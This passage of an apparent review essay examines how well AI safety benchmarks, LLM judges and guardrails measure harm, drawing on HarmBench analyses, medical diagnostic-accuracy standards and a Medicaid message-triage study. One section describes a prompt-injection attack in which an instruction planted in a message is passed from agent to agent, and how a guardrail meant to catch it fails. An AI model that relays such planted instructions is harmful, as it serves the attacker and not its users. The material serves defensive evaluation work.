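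Many of the scorers' sharpest disagreements were about what counted as harm. When a model explained how someone could use surveillance cameras to obtain private information, some scorers objected to the explanation, while others objected only to step-by-step instructions. They also disagreed about responses that refused a request but then discussed the topic. A formal rule has the same problem when the written policy behind it is ambiguous.

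The study used old models as judges, including GPT-4o-mini and ChatGLM2-6B, a small Chinese model. Better judges would probably make fewer mistakes in applying each definition, but the five definitions would still differ. The study also changed the judge, its instructions and its scale together, so it can't show which mattered most.

### Whether two benchmarks mean the same thing by "privacy"

Khan and Hadfield-Menell then applied Campbell and Fiske's test to ten categories of harm. For convergent evidence, they ranked the models on one harm in each benchmark and calculated how closely the benchmarks' rankings agreed. For discriminant evidence, they stayed within one benchmark and compared its ranking for that harm with its rankings for other harms. The table gives the average correlations for five of the ten categories:

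| Harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

If the benchmarks measure a harm well, the figure on the left should be higher. Fraud narrowly passes this test, while privacy and political campaigning fail badly. A benchmark's privacy ranking is far more similar to its own ranking for other harms than to another benchmark's privacy ranking, so a claim that one model protects privacy better than another may depend on the choice of benchmark.

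Only four of the ten categories passed, and three of those (adult content, physical harm and economic harm) passed by less than 0.01, which means very little with 13 models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this part of the study exploratory, partly because they matched the categories by name. Two benchmarks may both have a "privacy" category but test different things. As Cronbach and Meehl noted, when two tests unexpectedly fail to correlate, the result doesn't show whether the problem is in one test, the other, or the idea of the construct.

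The high figures on the right are also weaker evidence of a problem than they look. Three of the models had been altered to stop them refusing requests, and such models would tend to rank as unsafe on every harm. That alone would make the rankings for different harms similar, even if every scorer worked perfectly. The low figures on the left for privacy and political campaigning are harder to account for.

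Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger study of 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks that claimed to measure the same safety concept, such as refusal or bias, often ranked the models quite differently, and the correlation between some pairs of rankings was near zero or negative.

They also tested whether the scoring method explained which benchmarks produced similar rankings, using the benchmarks for refusal, reasoning and comprehension. When they divided the benchmarks into those scored by an LLM judge and all others, sharing a scoring method strongly predicted similar rankings (a coefficient of 0.526), while sharing a concept did not (−0.058). When they divided the methods into three types instead, sharing a concept also predicted similar rankings (0.138), but less strongly than sharing a method (0.275). The size of the effect therefore depends on how one groups the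 methods, but scoring method mattered more than concept in both analyses.

BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, seems to measure the wrong attribute. In one question, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just be reasoning badly. In Desai and colleagues' data, accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks.

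Some benchmarks pass this kind of test. OR-Bench measures over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests. Its rankings correlated much more strongly with those of other over-refusal benchmarks than with those of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension benchmarks. Desai and colleagues also warn that weak correlations between safety benchmarks don't prove the benchmarks are badly made, because a concept such as bias may consist of several separate things.

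### Several behaviours behind one HarmBench score

HarmBench is a set of about 400 prompts written to get a model to do something harmful. HELM Safety, a leaderboard run by Stanford researchers, includes HarmBench and reports a model's result as a single number. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, asked whether that number could measure one attribute, a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. They began with Borsboom and colleagues' condition that an attribute must exist before a test can measure it.

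The audit used the results of 81 models on 398 HarmBench prompts. HELM Safety has three other datasets that might measure the same tendency, but the models passed between 92% and 94% of those prompts on average, compared with 67% for HarmBench, which left too little variation to study. Two LLM judges had scored every answer, and Stewart and colleagues counted an answer as a pass only when both judges gave it a perfect score.

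They used item response theory, which predicts each result from the properties of the model and the prompt. With a single attribute, the chance that model i passes prompt j is

P = σ(a_j (θ_i − b_j))

Here θ_i is the model's tendency to refuse, b_j is the difficulty of the prompt, and a_j is how sharply the prompt separates models with a high tendency to refuse from those with a low one. σ converts the result into a probability.

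In this equation, a model with a higher θ than another should be more likely to pass each prompt, as long as a_j is positive. The equation allows for hard and easy prompts, but it can't describe two models that are each better at a different kind of prompt. Adding dimensions gives each model several values of θ, one for each kind of prompt.

HarmBench contains 199 direct requests, 99 requests set in a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues fitted each version of the equation to 80% of the results and predicted the other 20%. They measured errors by log-loss, on which lower is better. The last column converts this into the probability that the equation typically gave to what actually happened:

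| Version | Log-loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension, basic equation | 0.470 | 63% |
| One dimension, with a minimum chance of passing | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three dimensions, by type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven dimensions, by subject | 0.255 | 77% |

The 0.470 result makes the single dimension look worse than it is. An even simpler one-dimensional equation, which gives every prompt the same a_j, scored 0.330, so the basic equation may have fitted the data poorly for reasons other than having only one dimension. The fairer comparison is between 0.322 and 0.258, and the version with three dimensions did better in all five random splits of the data.

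Copyright explains much of this. Whether a model reproduces a song's lyrics depends mostly on whether it memorised them in training, so a model that never learned them can pass without refusing anything. In the version with three dimensions, the tendency to pass direct requests and the tendency to pass requests in context correlated at 0.785. The tendency to pass copyright requests correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603, respectively.

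When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright prompts, two dimensions still predicted better than one, but only by 0.278 to 0.293. The audit is therefore strong evidence against treating the full HarmBench score as one attribute, but weaker evidence against a general tendency to refuse dangerous requests, which might describe the remaining prompts fairly well.

They also looked for prompts on which OpenAI and Anthropic models performed differently despite having the same estimated tendency to refuse. If the score measured one thing, the developer shouldn't matter. They found 13 such prompts when they used a single score, but only one when they compared models separately within each type of request. The 13 differences may have come largely from mixing different types of request, though someone who saw only the single-score result might have attributed them to the companies' safety training.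 The analysis can't rule out real differences between the companies.

The results apply to HarmBench as HELM Safety scores it, for these 81 models. They show that one dimension is too few, but not how many there are, since three and seven work about equally well.

### When a label stands in for the harm

Developers sometimes test a check against a label that is easy to record and assume the label corresponds to the harm. Xiao examined DonkeyRail, a guardrail for AI agents that exchange messages. An attacker can plant an instruction in a message so that one agent passes it to the next. DonkeyRail is meant to detect this by measuring how closely an agent's reply resembles the texts the agent was given.

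Xiao measured the harm directly by observing what later agents did. A reply counted as harmful if the next two agents both followed the planted instruction, which was only to do a sum. In the main experiment, 19 replies by OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna were harmful by this measure. DonkeyRail missed 8 of them (58% sensitivity) and flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies (64% specificity).

Most of the false alarms occurred when users had asked for a quotation or a standard template. The agent copied the text because that was its task, and DonkeyRail flagged all 30 replies that completed such a task in full. The guardrail was responding to copying, which only sometimes accompanies the harm.

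Xiao also tried a stricter threshold that produced no false alarms on a separate set of 192 legitimate replies, but it didn't help. In the main experiment, DonkeyRail then caught only 1 of the 19 harmful replies and still flagged 15 legitimate ones, because the new requests and source texts had a different format. Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, produced no harmful replies, but the original threshold flagged 98 of 192 legitimate ones.

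These are small numbers from one artificial task, so they don't show how often DonkeyRail would fail in a real email system. But DonkeyRail had earlier scored 0.998 for separating harmful cases from harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That was on its developers' own test data, where the labels recorded whether a reply contained a particular phrase. In Xiao's experiment, where the labels recorded what later agents did, it scored 0.64 for separating harmful replies from legitimate ones. The two datasets differ in other ways too, so the labels may not account for the whole drop.

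Xiao also proves that a check's perfect score on such a proxy label guarantees nothing about its performance on the target. Suppose a check gives items scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the proxy label is "harmful" for exactly those scoring above one half, so the check separates the proxy labels perfectly. Suppose also that the true label matches the proxy for a random share a of the items and is the opposite for the rest.

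A truly harmful item has a score in the upper half with probability a, and a truly harmless one with probability 1 − a. If we pick one of each at random, the chance that the harmful item scores higher is

a² + ½a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)a = a

The a² term covers pairs in which the harmful item is in the upper half and the harmless one is in the lower half. The other two terms cover pairs in the same half, where each item is equally likely to score higher. Since a can be anything from 0 to 1, a check can score perfectly on the proxy and have any result on the target, just as it can agree perfectly with itself and have any accuracy.

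Extra evidence can show that a check's performance against proxy labels is close to its performance against actual harm. The two must be close if the scores of truly harmful items are distributed almost like those of items labeled "harmful", and the same is true of harmless items. To show this, somebody has to determine which items in a sample are truly harmful.

### How common these problems are

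In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that proxies often rest on other proxies. The prompts stand in for an abstract idea of safety, and a number stands in for the model's answers to them. Only 38% of the benchmarks based their definitions or proxies on an established framework, regulation or social standard. About 81% covered only known risks that the developers had specified in advance, and 79% relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates, which count a mild insult and a recipe for a poison as equal failures. The reviewers classified the benchmarks by hand and regard the exact counts as indicative.

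Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, similarly conclude from 373 studies of language models that safety scores can improve while the property they stand for remains uncertain. They also cite a review of 445 papers on AI benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Psychologists often neglect construct validity too. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few of them have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and concludes that "Without valid measures even replicable results are uninformative."

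### Whether a combined score can still rank models

A combined score can be useful even if it reflects several attributes rather than one. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. It adds up five signs, including heart rate and skin colour, that don't have to rise and fall together. Stewart and colleagues accept that a combined safety score can rank models by overall safety, and that this is enough for some purposes.

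Khan and Hadfield-Menell's results support this for very safe and very unsafe models. Google's Gemma 2 was among the three safest of the 13 models in every combination they ranked, and two of the models altered to stop refusing were always among the four least safe. The rankings were much less stable in the middle, where one model adapted for finance moved across nine places depending on the prompts and scorer. A combined score is therefore more reliable for helping a buyer rule out a very unsafe model than for choosing between two ordinary ones.

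A combined score also hides differences that may matter a lot. Suppose one model passes all 100 of HarmBench's copyright prompts but fails 100 of the other 298, while another fails every copyright prompt and passes the rest. Both score 74.9%. A music publisher might prefer the first model, but a company worried about weapons or cybercrime would much prefer the second.

The weight each topic gets in a score also needs justification. Copyright makes up a quarter of the HarmBench score because a quarter of the prompts concern it, but that is no reason to think it accounts for a quarter of a model's safety. On Kane's approach, anyone who uses the score to choose a model should explain why those weights suit the choice.

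The defence of rankings is even weaker for a guardrail, which must block or allow each request. A guardrail can have the best combined score on the market and still miss most of the requests a particular operator most needs to block.

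## Criterion validity: testing the verdicts against an independent standard

To find out how many harmful requests a safety check misses, someone has to decide independently of the check which requests are harmful. Medical researchers do this whenever they evaluate a new diagnostic test, and most of their rules apply equally well to AI safety checks.

### How medicine runs an accuracy study

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every report of a diagnostic accuracy study should contain. A bank could follow the same list to test a check meant to stop customers from using its chatbot to plan fraud.

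The bank first writes down what counts as planning fraud and what it will do with the check's verdicts. A check that blocks requests on its own has to be right more often than one that only passes them to staff.

Next, the bank draws cases from the requests its chatbot actually receives, either at random or by taking every request from a certain period. Hand-picked cases tend to be too easy. If the harmful ones are all blatant and the harmless ones are all about opening hours, almost any check will score well. Bossuyt and colleagues warn of the medical version of this mistake, using only healthy people as the comparison group.

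Experts then label each request without seeing the check's verdict, which researchers call blinding. The people running the check shouldn't know the experts' labels either. For software, this mainly means that developers don't adjust the check after seeing the test cases' labels.

If the check produces a score, the bank also needs to choose a threshold above which it will block a request, and it should do so before seeing any results. Someone who tries 100 thresholds on the test cases and reports the best result will usually overstate how well the check performs.

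Finally, the bank reports all four cells of the table comparing verdicts with the truth, with confidence intervals to show how far off the estimates might be because of which cases were sampled. Researchers often leave these figures out. The review *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis* found that many studies reported too few figures for a reader to reconstruct the table. Under STARD-AI, a newer version of the checklist for AI tests, researchers should also report where the data came from and how people labelled them, according to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*.

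A complete report can still describe a badly designed study. Reviewers judge the design with a separate set of questions called QUADAS, which they use to check, for example, whether the choice of cases could have biased the result. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* describes an extension, QUADAS-C, for studies that compare two or more tests. Reviewers use it to check whether researchers gave every test the same cases or assigned the cases at random, and whether the people interpreting one test knew the results of another. A buyer choosing between two guardrails should likewise run both on the same requests, since figures from two vendors' separate tests may differ only because the requests did.

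### Why agreement with another check is not accuracy

A vendor may test a new check against an established one because running a second check is much cheaper than paying experts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often sees the same approach from makers of diagnostic tests. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) accepts such comparisons when no reference standard is available, but advises manufacturers to call the results positive and negative percent agreement instead of sensitivity and specificity. The calculations are the same, but the new test is being compared with another test instead of the patient's true condition.

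According to the guidance, "Two tests could agree and both be wrong." If an established check catches 30 of 50 harmful requests and a new one gives the same verdict on every request, the new check will have 100% positive and negative agreement with the established one and will miss the same 20 harmful requests.

Percent agreement also depends on which check's flags are used as the denominator. If the established check flags 20 requests, the new one flags 30, and 15 are on both lists, agreement is 75% of the established check's flags but only 50% of the new one's. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers to state which calculation they did.

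When experts can't label every case, the FDA suggests having them label a subset and adjusting the results. In the earlier invented example, a check flagged 135 of 1,000 requests, of which 40 were harmful, and passed 865, of which 10 were harmful. Experts could label all the flagged requests and a random fifth of the passed requests. They would find the 40 harmful requests that the check caught and, on average, 2 that it missed. Calculating sensitivity directly from those labels gives 40 of 42, or 95%. But the 2 misses represent 10, so the correct estimate is 40 of 50, or 80%. A vendor whose experts review only flagged requests can't estimate sensitivity.

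The FDA gives special attention to discrepant resolution, in which someone rechecks only the cases where the test and the comparison disagree. If a check matches a set of cheap labels on 900 of 1,000 requests, and an expert who reviews the other 100 sides with the check on half of them, agreement rises from 90% to 95%. Tossing a coin for each disagreement would have raised it by about as much. Agreement can't fall, because the expert never reviews the cases where the check and the label were both wrong.

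### A test on 2,000 patient messages

*AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested safety checks on 2,000 text messages that patients had sent to a care network. The patients lived in Virginia, Washington and Ohio and were on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The checks had to flag messages that described a hazard, such as an overdose or a heart problem, so that a clinician could respond quickly.

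Three physicians labelled every message without seeing any tool's verdict or, at first, one another's labels, and the majority decided. They found 165 hazards and 1,835 harmless messages. The table shows how most of the single tools did:

| Tool | Hazards caught, of 165 | Sensitivity | False alarms, of 1,835 | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 1.8% | 10 | 99.5% |
| Keyword and pattern rules | 10 | 6.1% | 32 | 98.3% |
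| Multi-category classifier | 11 | 6.7% | 51 | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 29.7% | 237 | 87.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 53 | 32.1% | 252 | 86.3% |
| Action recommender | 70 | 42.4% | 363 | 80.2% |
| XGBoost classifier | 70 | 42.4% | 507 | 72.4% |
| Logistic regression | 160 | 97.0% | 1,665 | 9.3% |

The keyword rules always give the same verdict on the same input, but they missed 155 of the 165 hazards. The 95% confidence interval for their sensitivity runs from 3.3% to 10.8%, so an unlucky sample doesn't explain the result. Their accuracy was 90.65%, but a check that never flagged anything would have scored 91.75%, which is higher than every tool in the table.

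About 24% of the messages the rules flagged were hazards, compared with 8% of all messages, but the rules flagged only 42. Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, is just as repeatable but flagged too many messages, more than nine in ten.

Basu and colleagues ran Claude and Gemini at temperature 0, and the paper gives no temperature for GPT-5.5. They told the models to put patient safety first and to escalate when in doubt, but Gemini flagged only 13 of the 2,000 messages. Combining it with Claude didn't help, because Gemini caught no hazard that Claude had missed. The makers of all three models have since released newer ones, which may do better.

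The models did far better on 41 cases that physicians had written for testing, 27 of which described hazards. Basu and colleagues also tried giving each model eight similar messages with the correct labels as examples. The table shows the sensitivity in each condition:

| | Written cases | Written cases, with examples | Real messages | Real messages, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.5% | 100% | 29.7% | 21.8% |
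| GPT-5.5 | 85.2% | 100% | 32.1% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 74.1% | 1.8% | 2.4% |

The examples led two of the models to catch every hazard in the written cases but made them slightly worse on real messages. Testing only on the written cases would have missed the decline.

The comparison between tools is less reliable than the individual results. The classifiers were trained on messages from the same kind of patient and the language models were not, so the table doesn't show which type of tool is better in general.

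The quality of the physicians' labels matters too. The physicians agreed well, with a kappa of 0.82, but because hazards were rare, that kappa still implies they split two to one on roughly 80 messages. Even if the majority was wrong on all of these, in whichever direction most lowered the keyword rules' measured sensitivity, the rules' true sensitivity would be only about 28%.

Several of the authors work for Waymark, a company that provides care to Medicaid patients. The multi-category classifier and the action recommender in the table are parts of a system that appears to be Waymark's own. This is a reason for caution about any result that favours the system, but Basu and colleagues found that nothing they tested, including this system, was fit to work unsupervised.

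Their standard for unsupervised use was sensitivity and specificity of at least 80% each. No single tool met it, and neither did any of 217 ways of combining the tools' verdicts or 156 sequences in which a second tool had to confirm the first one's flag. The best balanced combination flagged a message if at least three tools did, and reached 68.5% sensitivity and 57.5% specificity.

Two set-ups met a lower standard, which required a sensitivity of at least 80% and assumed that a clinician would review every flagged message. One used logistic regression with a higher threshold. It caught 85.5% of hazards and missed 12 per 1,000 messages, but sent clinicians 729 of every 1,000 messages. The other flagged any message that at least two tools had flagged. It caught 93.9% of hazards, missed 5 per 1,000 messages, and produced 878 alerts per 1,000. The paper gives the number of tools in this set-up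 as 13 in its text but 10 in one of its tables.

These sensitivities are less impressive given how many messages each set-up flagged. The first flagged 72.9% of messages and caught 141 of the 165 hazards, but a random 72.9% would have included about 120. The second flagged 87.8% and caught 155, compared with about 145 in a random sample of that size. The 244 messages that the second set-up did not flag included 10 hazards, a rate of 4.1%, which is about half the rate in the whole sample.

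### Choosing the threshold

The same classifier can have almost any sensitivity, depending on where the operator sets the threshold. Basu and colleagues' results for logistic regression show the range:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed hazards per 1,000 messages | False alarms per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 97.0% | 9.3% | 2.5 | 833 |
| Sensitivity of at least 85% | 85.5% | 28.2% | 12 | 659 |
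| Sensitivity and specificity about equal | 55.1% | 56.4% | 37 | 400 |
| Specificity of at least 80% | 30.3% | 80% | 57.5 | 184 |
| Specificity of at least 95% | 6.1% | 95% | 77.5 | 46 |

The classifier is equally deterministic in every row. In the last one, it catches 10 hazards, the same number as the keyword rules.

The best row depends on how much worse a missed hazard is than a false alarm. If a miss is r times as bad, a threshold's score is its false alarms plus r times its misses, and lower is better. Basu and colleagues trained one of their tools with r set to 25. At that ratio, the set-up with 729 alerts scores 959 per 1,000 messages and the one with 878 alerts scores 926. Having clinicians read every message would score 918, since it would produce 918 unnecessary reviews and no misses. Only the classifier's original setting would score lower, at 895.

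The ratio of 25 was chosen for training, not derived from measured harm, and changing it can change the ranking. With a ratio of 20, both set-ups would be slightly better than reading everything. A vendor can't choose the ratio for a buyer without knowing what happens after a miss and who handles the false alarms.

The set-up that gave 85.5% also shows why researchers should fix thresholds in advance. Basu and colleagues write that they fixed all their thresholds before the test, but they found this set-up by searching every threshold and combination for the highest specificity at a sensitivity of 85% or more. They appear to have searched on the test messages themselves, so the set-up might do a little worse on new messages. The confidence interval for its sensitivity, from 79.3% to 90.0%, also extends just below the 80% target.

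### Labels that depend on the check

The FDA describes a bias, which researchers call incorporation bias, that arises when the result of the test under evaluation helps determine the reference diagnosis. In a safety evaluation, it can occur when reviewers see the check's warning next to the text they are labelling.

We can calculate the size of this effect for the check that caught 40 of 50 harmful requests and falsely flagged 95 of 950 harmless ones. Suppose the reviewers are perfect judges but accept the check's verdict without thinking on a random fifth of the requests. They will label 2 of the check's 10 misses as harmless and 19 of its 95 false alarms as harmful. By their labels, there are 67 harmful requests, and the check caught 59 of them. Its apparent sensitivity rises from 80% to 88%, and the share of its flags that seem correct rises from 30% to 44%.

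If the reviewers always accepted the check's verdict, the check would appear perfect. Labelling more requests the same way wouldn't correct this, because the FDA notes that a larger sample doesn't reduce bias.

A company can create the same problem without any reviewers. If it counts a request as harmful only when someone has filed an incident report, and staff mostly report requests that the check has flagged, most of the misses will not be counted. A developer might also test a new version of a check against labels from an old version, in which case every error the new version has fixed will be scored as a mistake. Even labels that are independent of the check can represent the wrong thing, as with the guardrail that detected copied text.

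### Labels from a similar model

Language models can label thousands of answers for the price of a few hours of an expert's time, so developers often use one model's labels to test another. But both models may make the same mistakes, as judges on a panel can.

Data from *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) show how much this can matter. The paper's safety benchmark uses a language model, Hy3, to write a marking guide for each prompt. LLM judges, including Hy3, then use the guide to decide whether an answer is unsafe. People labelled 236 of the answers to provide a reference standard.

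| Judge, using the marking guides | Agreement with people | Agreement with Hy3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hy3 | 95.3% | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90.3% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89.4% | 93.3% |

If Li and colleagues had used Hy3's verdicts as the reference instead of human verdicts, the other two judges would have seemed to make over a third fewer errors. Some of the gap could be because the two columns cover different sets of answers.

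The results give little support for the idea that Hy3 did best because it was following guides it had written itself. Even with a generic prompt, Hy3's verdicts matched the human labels most often, at 87.3%. The guides raised its agreement with the labels by 8 percentage points and DeepSeek's by 9. Li and colleagues could check this only because they had the human labels.

Giving a model the role of an expert doesn't ensure that its labels match those of human experts. In *A Multiassessment and Multiprofessional Agents Approach for Medical Chatbot Risk Estimation*, Tamayo, Nishiyama and colleagues (2026) had instances of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, play specialists in medicine, ethics and law. They could consult retrieved documents, and a final instance weighed their assessments. The system decided whether each chatbot answer was medically, ethically or legally risky, and the researchers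 compared its decisions with labels from human experts. All three decisions matched the experts' labels for 76 of 126 answers, or 60%.

Requiring three correct labels at once is a strict test, and a current model would probably do better. But if this panel had been the reference standard for a guardrail, 40% of the test cases would have had at least one wrong label.

A model's stated reasons don't necessarily make its labels safer to use. In *Measurement Without Validity*'s survey of 55 papers, three LLMs had to quote the sentence that supported each classification. Between 8% and 10% of the quotations did not appear in the paper they were supposed to come from.

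### Experts who make mistakes

Independent experts also make errors, and even a few errors can distort the results badly when harm is rare. Imagine testing a perfect check on 1,000 requests, of which 50 are harmful. The experts miss 5 of the harmful requests and wrongly label 19 of the 950 harmless ones, or 2%, as harmful. The check flags only 45 of the 64 requests they labelled harmful, so its measured sensitivity is 70%.

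In this example, the experts' errors make the check look worse than it is because the check doesn't share them, whereas shared errors would make it look better. The direction of the bias therefore depends on how the two sets of errors are related, which is hard to find out without a third, better source of labels.

Averaging several experts' scores reduces random error, so a judge's agreement with the average is not directly comparable to one expert's agreement with another. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated three qualities of chatbots' emotional support, called soothe, reframe and endorse. On 60 responses, the experts' agreement with each other ranged from a kappa of 0.80 for soothe to 0.40 for endorse. Two LLM judges' agreement with the experts' average was between 0.63 and 0.72 on all three qualities. For this reason, the paper warns against concluding that the judges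 outperformed the experts on endorse.

Spearman's formula shows how large this effect can be. If two experts' scores correlate at 0.40 because each expert has added independent random error to the same true score, a judge that always returned the true score would correlate at 0.63 with either expert and at 0.76 with their average. A good judge should therefore agree with the experts' average more than the experts agree with each other, but a judge that makes some errors of its own could do so too.

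### Experts who disagree on principle

Averaging experts' ratings makes less sense when the experts disagree about what a good answer is. *Measurement Without Validity* cites a study by Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*. Three psychiatrists in that study rated chatbots' answers about mental health, and the intraclass correlations for their ratings were between 0.087 and 0.295.

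The psychiatrists rated 360 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, without knowing which model had written which. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and the severity of possible harm. They had spent 90 minutes beforehand going through the scales and discussing practice cases, but their agreement was still poor on all eight qualities. They disagreed more about answers on suicide and self-harm than about answers on attention disorders.

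Agreement was lowest on whether an answer made the chatbot's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Another gave 170 answers a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

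A simple average would give such an answer a 3, which reflects neither view. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from different but coherent clinical philosophies and that better measurement won't remove it. *Measurement Without Validity* concludes from the same figures that nobody had specified the construct well enough to measure it reliably.

The operator of a guardrail can decide that every answer about mental health must include an explicit reminder, and experts would then probably agree on which answers contain one. That would settle what the check has to detect, but not whether the rule is good for patients. The low correlations also partly reflect how little one psychiatrist's scores varied.

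Some evidence suggests that more specific criteria help. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) presents criteria, written with psychologists and psychiatrists, for answering users with symptoms of psychosis. Raters who applied the criteria reached substantial agreement. However, the paper lists using experts as raters as future work, so it shows that people can apply the criteria consistently, but not that psychiatrists working independently would reach the same verdicts.

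Jafari and colleagues cite earlier work in favour of keeping each expert's label instead of merging them. One way to do this for a safety check is to report separate results for cases where the experts agreed and cases where they didn't. Suppose two experts agree on 900 of 1,000 answers, and the check matches them on 855 of those. On the other 100, it matches the strict expert 20 times and the lenient one 80 times. Its accuracy is 95% on the undisputed answers, 87.5% overall by the strict expert's labels, and 93.5% overall by the lenient expert's. An operator who shares the strict expert's view should use the 87.5% figure.

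Accepting either label on the 100 disputed answers would make any verdict on them count as correct, even one decided by a coin toss. The check would score 95.5% by this standard. A check could also follow the strict view for some users and the lenient view for others. Each verdict would be defensible, but neither expert would accept the overall pattern.

### Why repeated runs are not new evidence

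A vendor may report that a check caught every harmful request in a test. How much this shows depends on the number of different requests. If the check misses a random harmful request with probability p, the chance that it catches all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result is the one that would produce it 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

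For small p, the solution is approximately p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Harmful requests tested, with no misses | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

Now suppose the vendor runs the check 1,000 times on the same 30 harmful requests and it never misses one. Putting all 30,000 correct verdicts into the formula would give a miss rate of at most 0.01%. But if the check is deterministic, the other 999 runs only repeat the first. The test still covers only 30 requests, so the miss rate on other requests could be as high as 10%.

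Repeated runs add a little more information if the check is partly random. We can calculate how much by using the earlier formula for effective votes and treating runs as judges. If the correlation between runs on the same request is 0.9, running 30 requests 1,000 times each gives about as much information as running 33 requests once each.

Medical regulators apply the same principle to patients. *HHS's Points to Consider for Collection of Data*, from the US Department of Health and Human Services, states that the usual regression analysis requires only one pair of samples from each patient. Researchers who use more must account separately for differences between patients and within each patient. The 2,000 Medicaid messages came from 1,679 patients, but the study's confidence intervals treat every message as independent, so they may be slightly too narrow.

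Rewording can similarly make a test look larger than it is. If a developer has a language model write 100 versions of each of 30 harmful requests, the 3,000 versions test whether the check depends on wording, but they cover only 30 kinds of harm. A check that recognises one version of a request will often recognise the rest.

Finding enough different harmful requests is usually the most expensive part of such a test. About one in twelve of the Medicaid messages described a hazard. To show that a check misses no more than about 1% of such hazards, researchers would need around 300 of them, so physicians would have to label about 3,600 randomly chosen messages. The check would have to catch every hazard, because one miss would raise the highest plausible miss rate to about 1.6%.

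## From the test set to live use: why a measured accuracy may not hold

A test measures how well a check did on one set of items. In live use, harmful requests may be much rarer than in the test and harder to recognise. Requests also change over time, and some people write theirs to get past the check. A check can give the same verdict each time it is rerun on a test item and still do much worse in live use.

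### When harm is rare

As the earlier table of verdict against truth showed, positive predictive value (PPV) falls as harm gets rarer. The general formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The numerator is the share of all items that are harmful and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share of all items that are harmless but flagged.

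Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. Hazards made up 65.9% of the written cases in the Medicaid study and 8.25% of the real messages, and in some products perhaps one request in 1,000 is harmful. For 100,000 items, the results are:

| Prevalence | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65.9% | 52,720 | 6,820 | 89% |
| 8.25% | 6,600 | 18,350 | 26% |
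| 0.1% | 80 | 19,980 | 0.4% |

Overall accuracy is 80% in every row, but the work of reviewing the flags would differ greatly between rows. In the last row, only about one flag in 250 would be a harmful item, so at a minute per flag, reviewers would need over four hours to find each one. A reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 99.6% of the time but would miss all 80 harmful items among them.

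*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an early screening process for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The process produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged from it.

A flag multiplies the odds that an item is harmful by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which here is 0.8/0.2, or 4, so odds of 1 to 999 become only 4 to 999. For half of the flags to be right, the multiplier would have to be 999. A check with 90% sensitivity could then falsely flag only about 0.09% of harmless items. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) calculates that even a defence that stops 90% of attacks and passes 99.9% of harmless interactions has a PPV of 47.4% at this prevalence.

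The same paper recommends reporting PPV for a range of prevalences, because operators rarely know the true one. It also suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks may be more common. A low PPV can be acceptable if a flag calls only for a small step, such as phoning a customer before a large transfer.

Published evaluations seldom test how a detector's accuracy changes with the share of attacks in the data. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents that an attacker has taken over or that behave abnormally. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test sets that contained both these and normal cases, and no evaluation varied the share.

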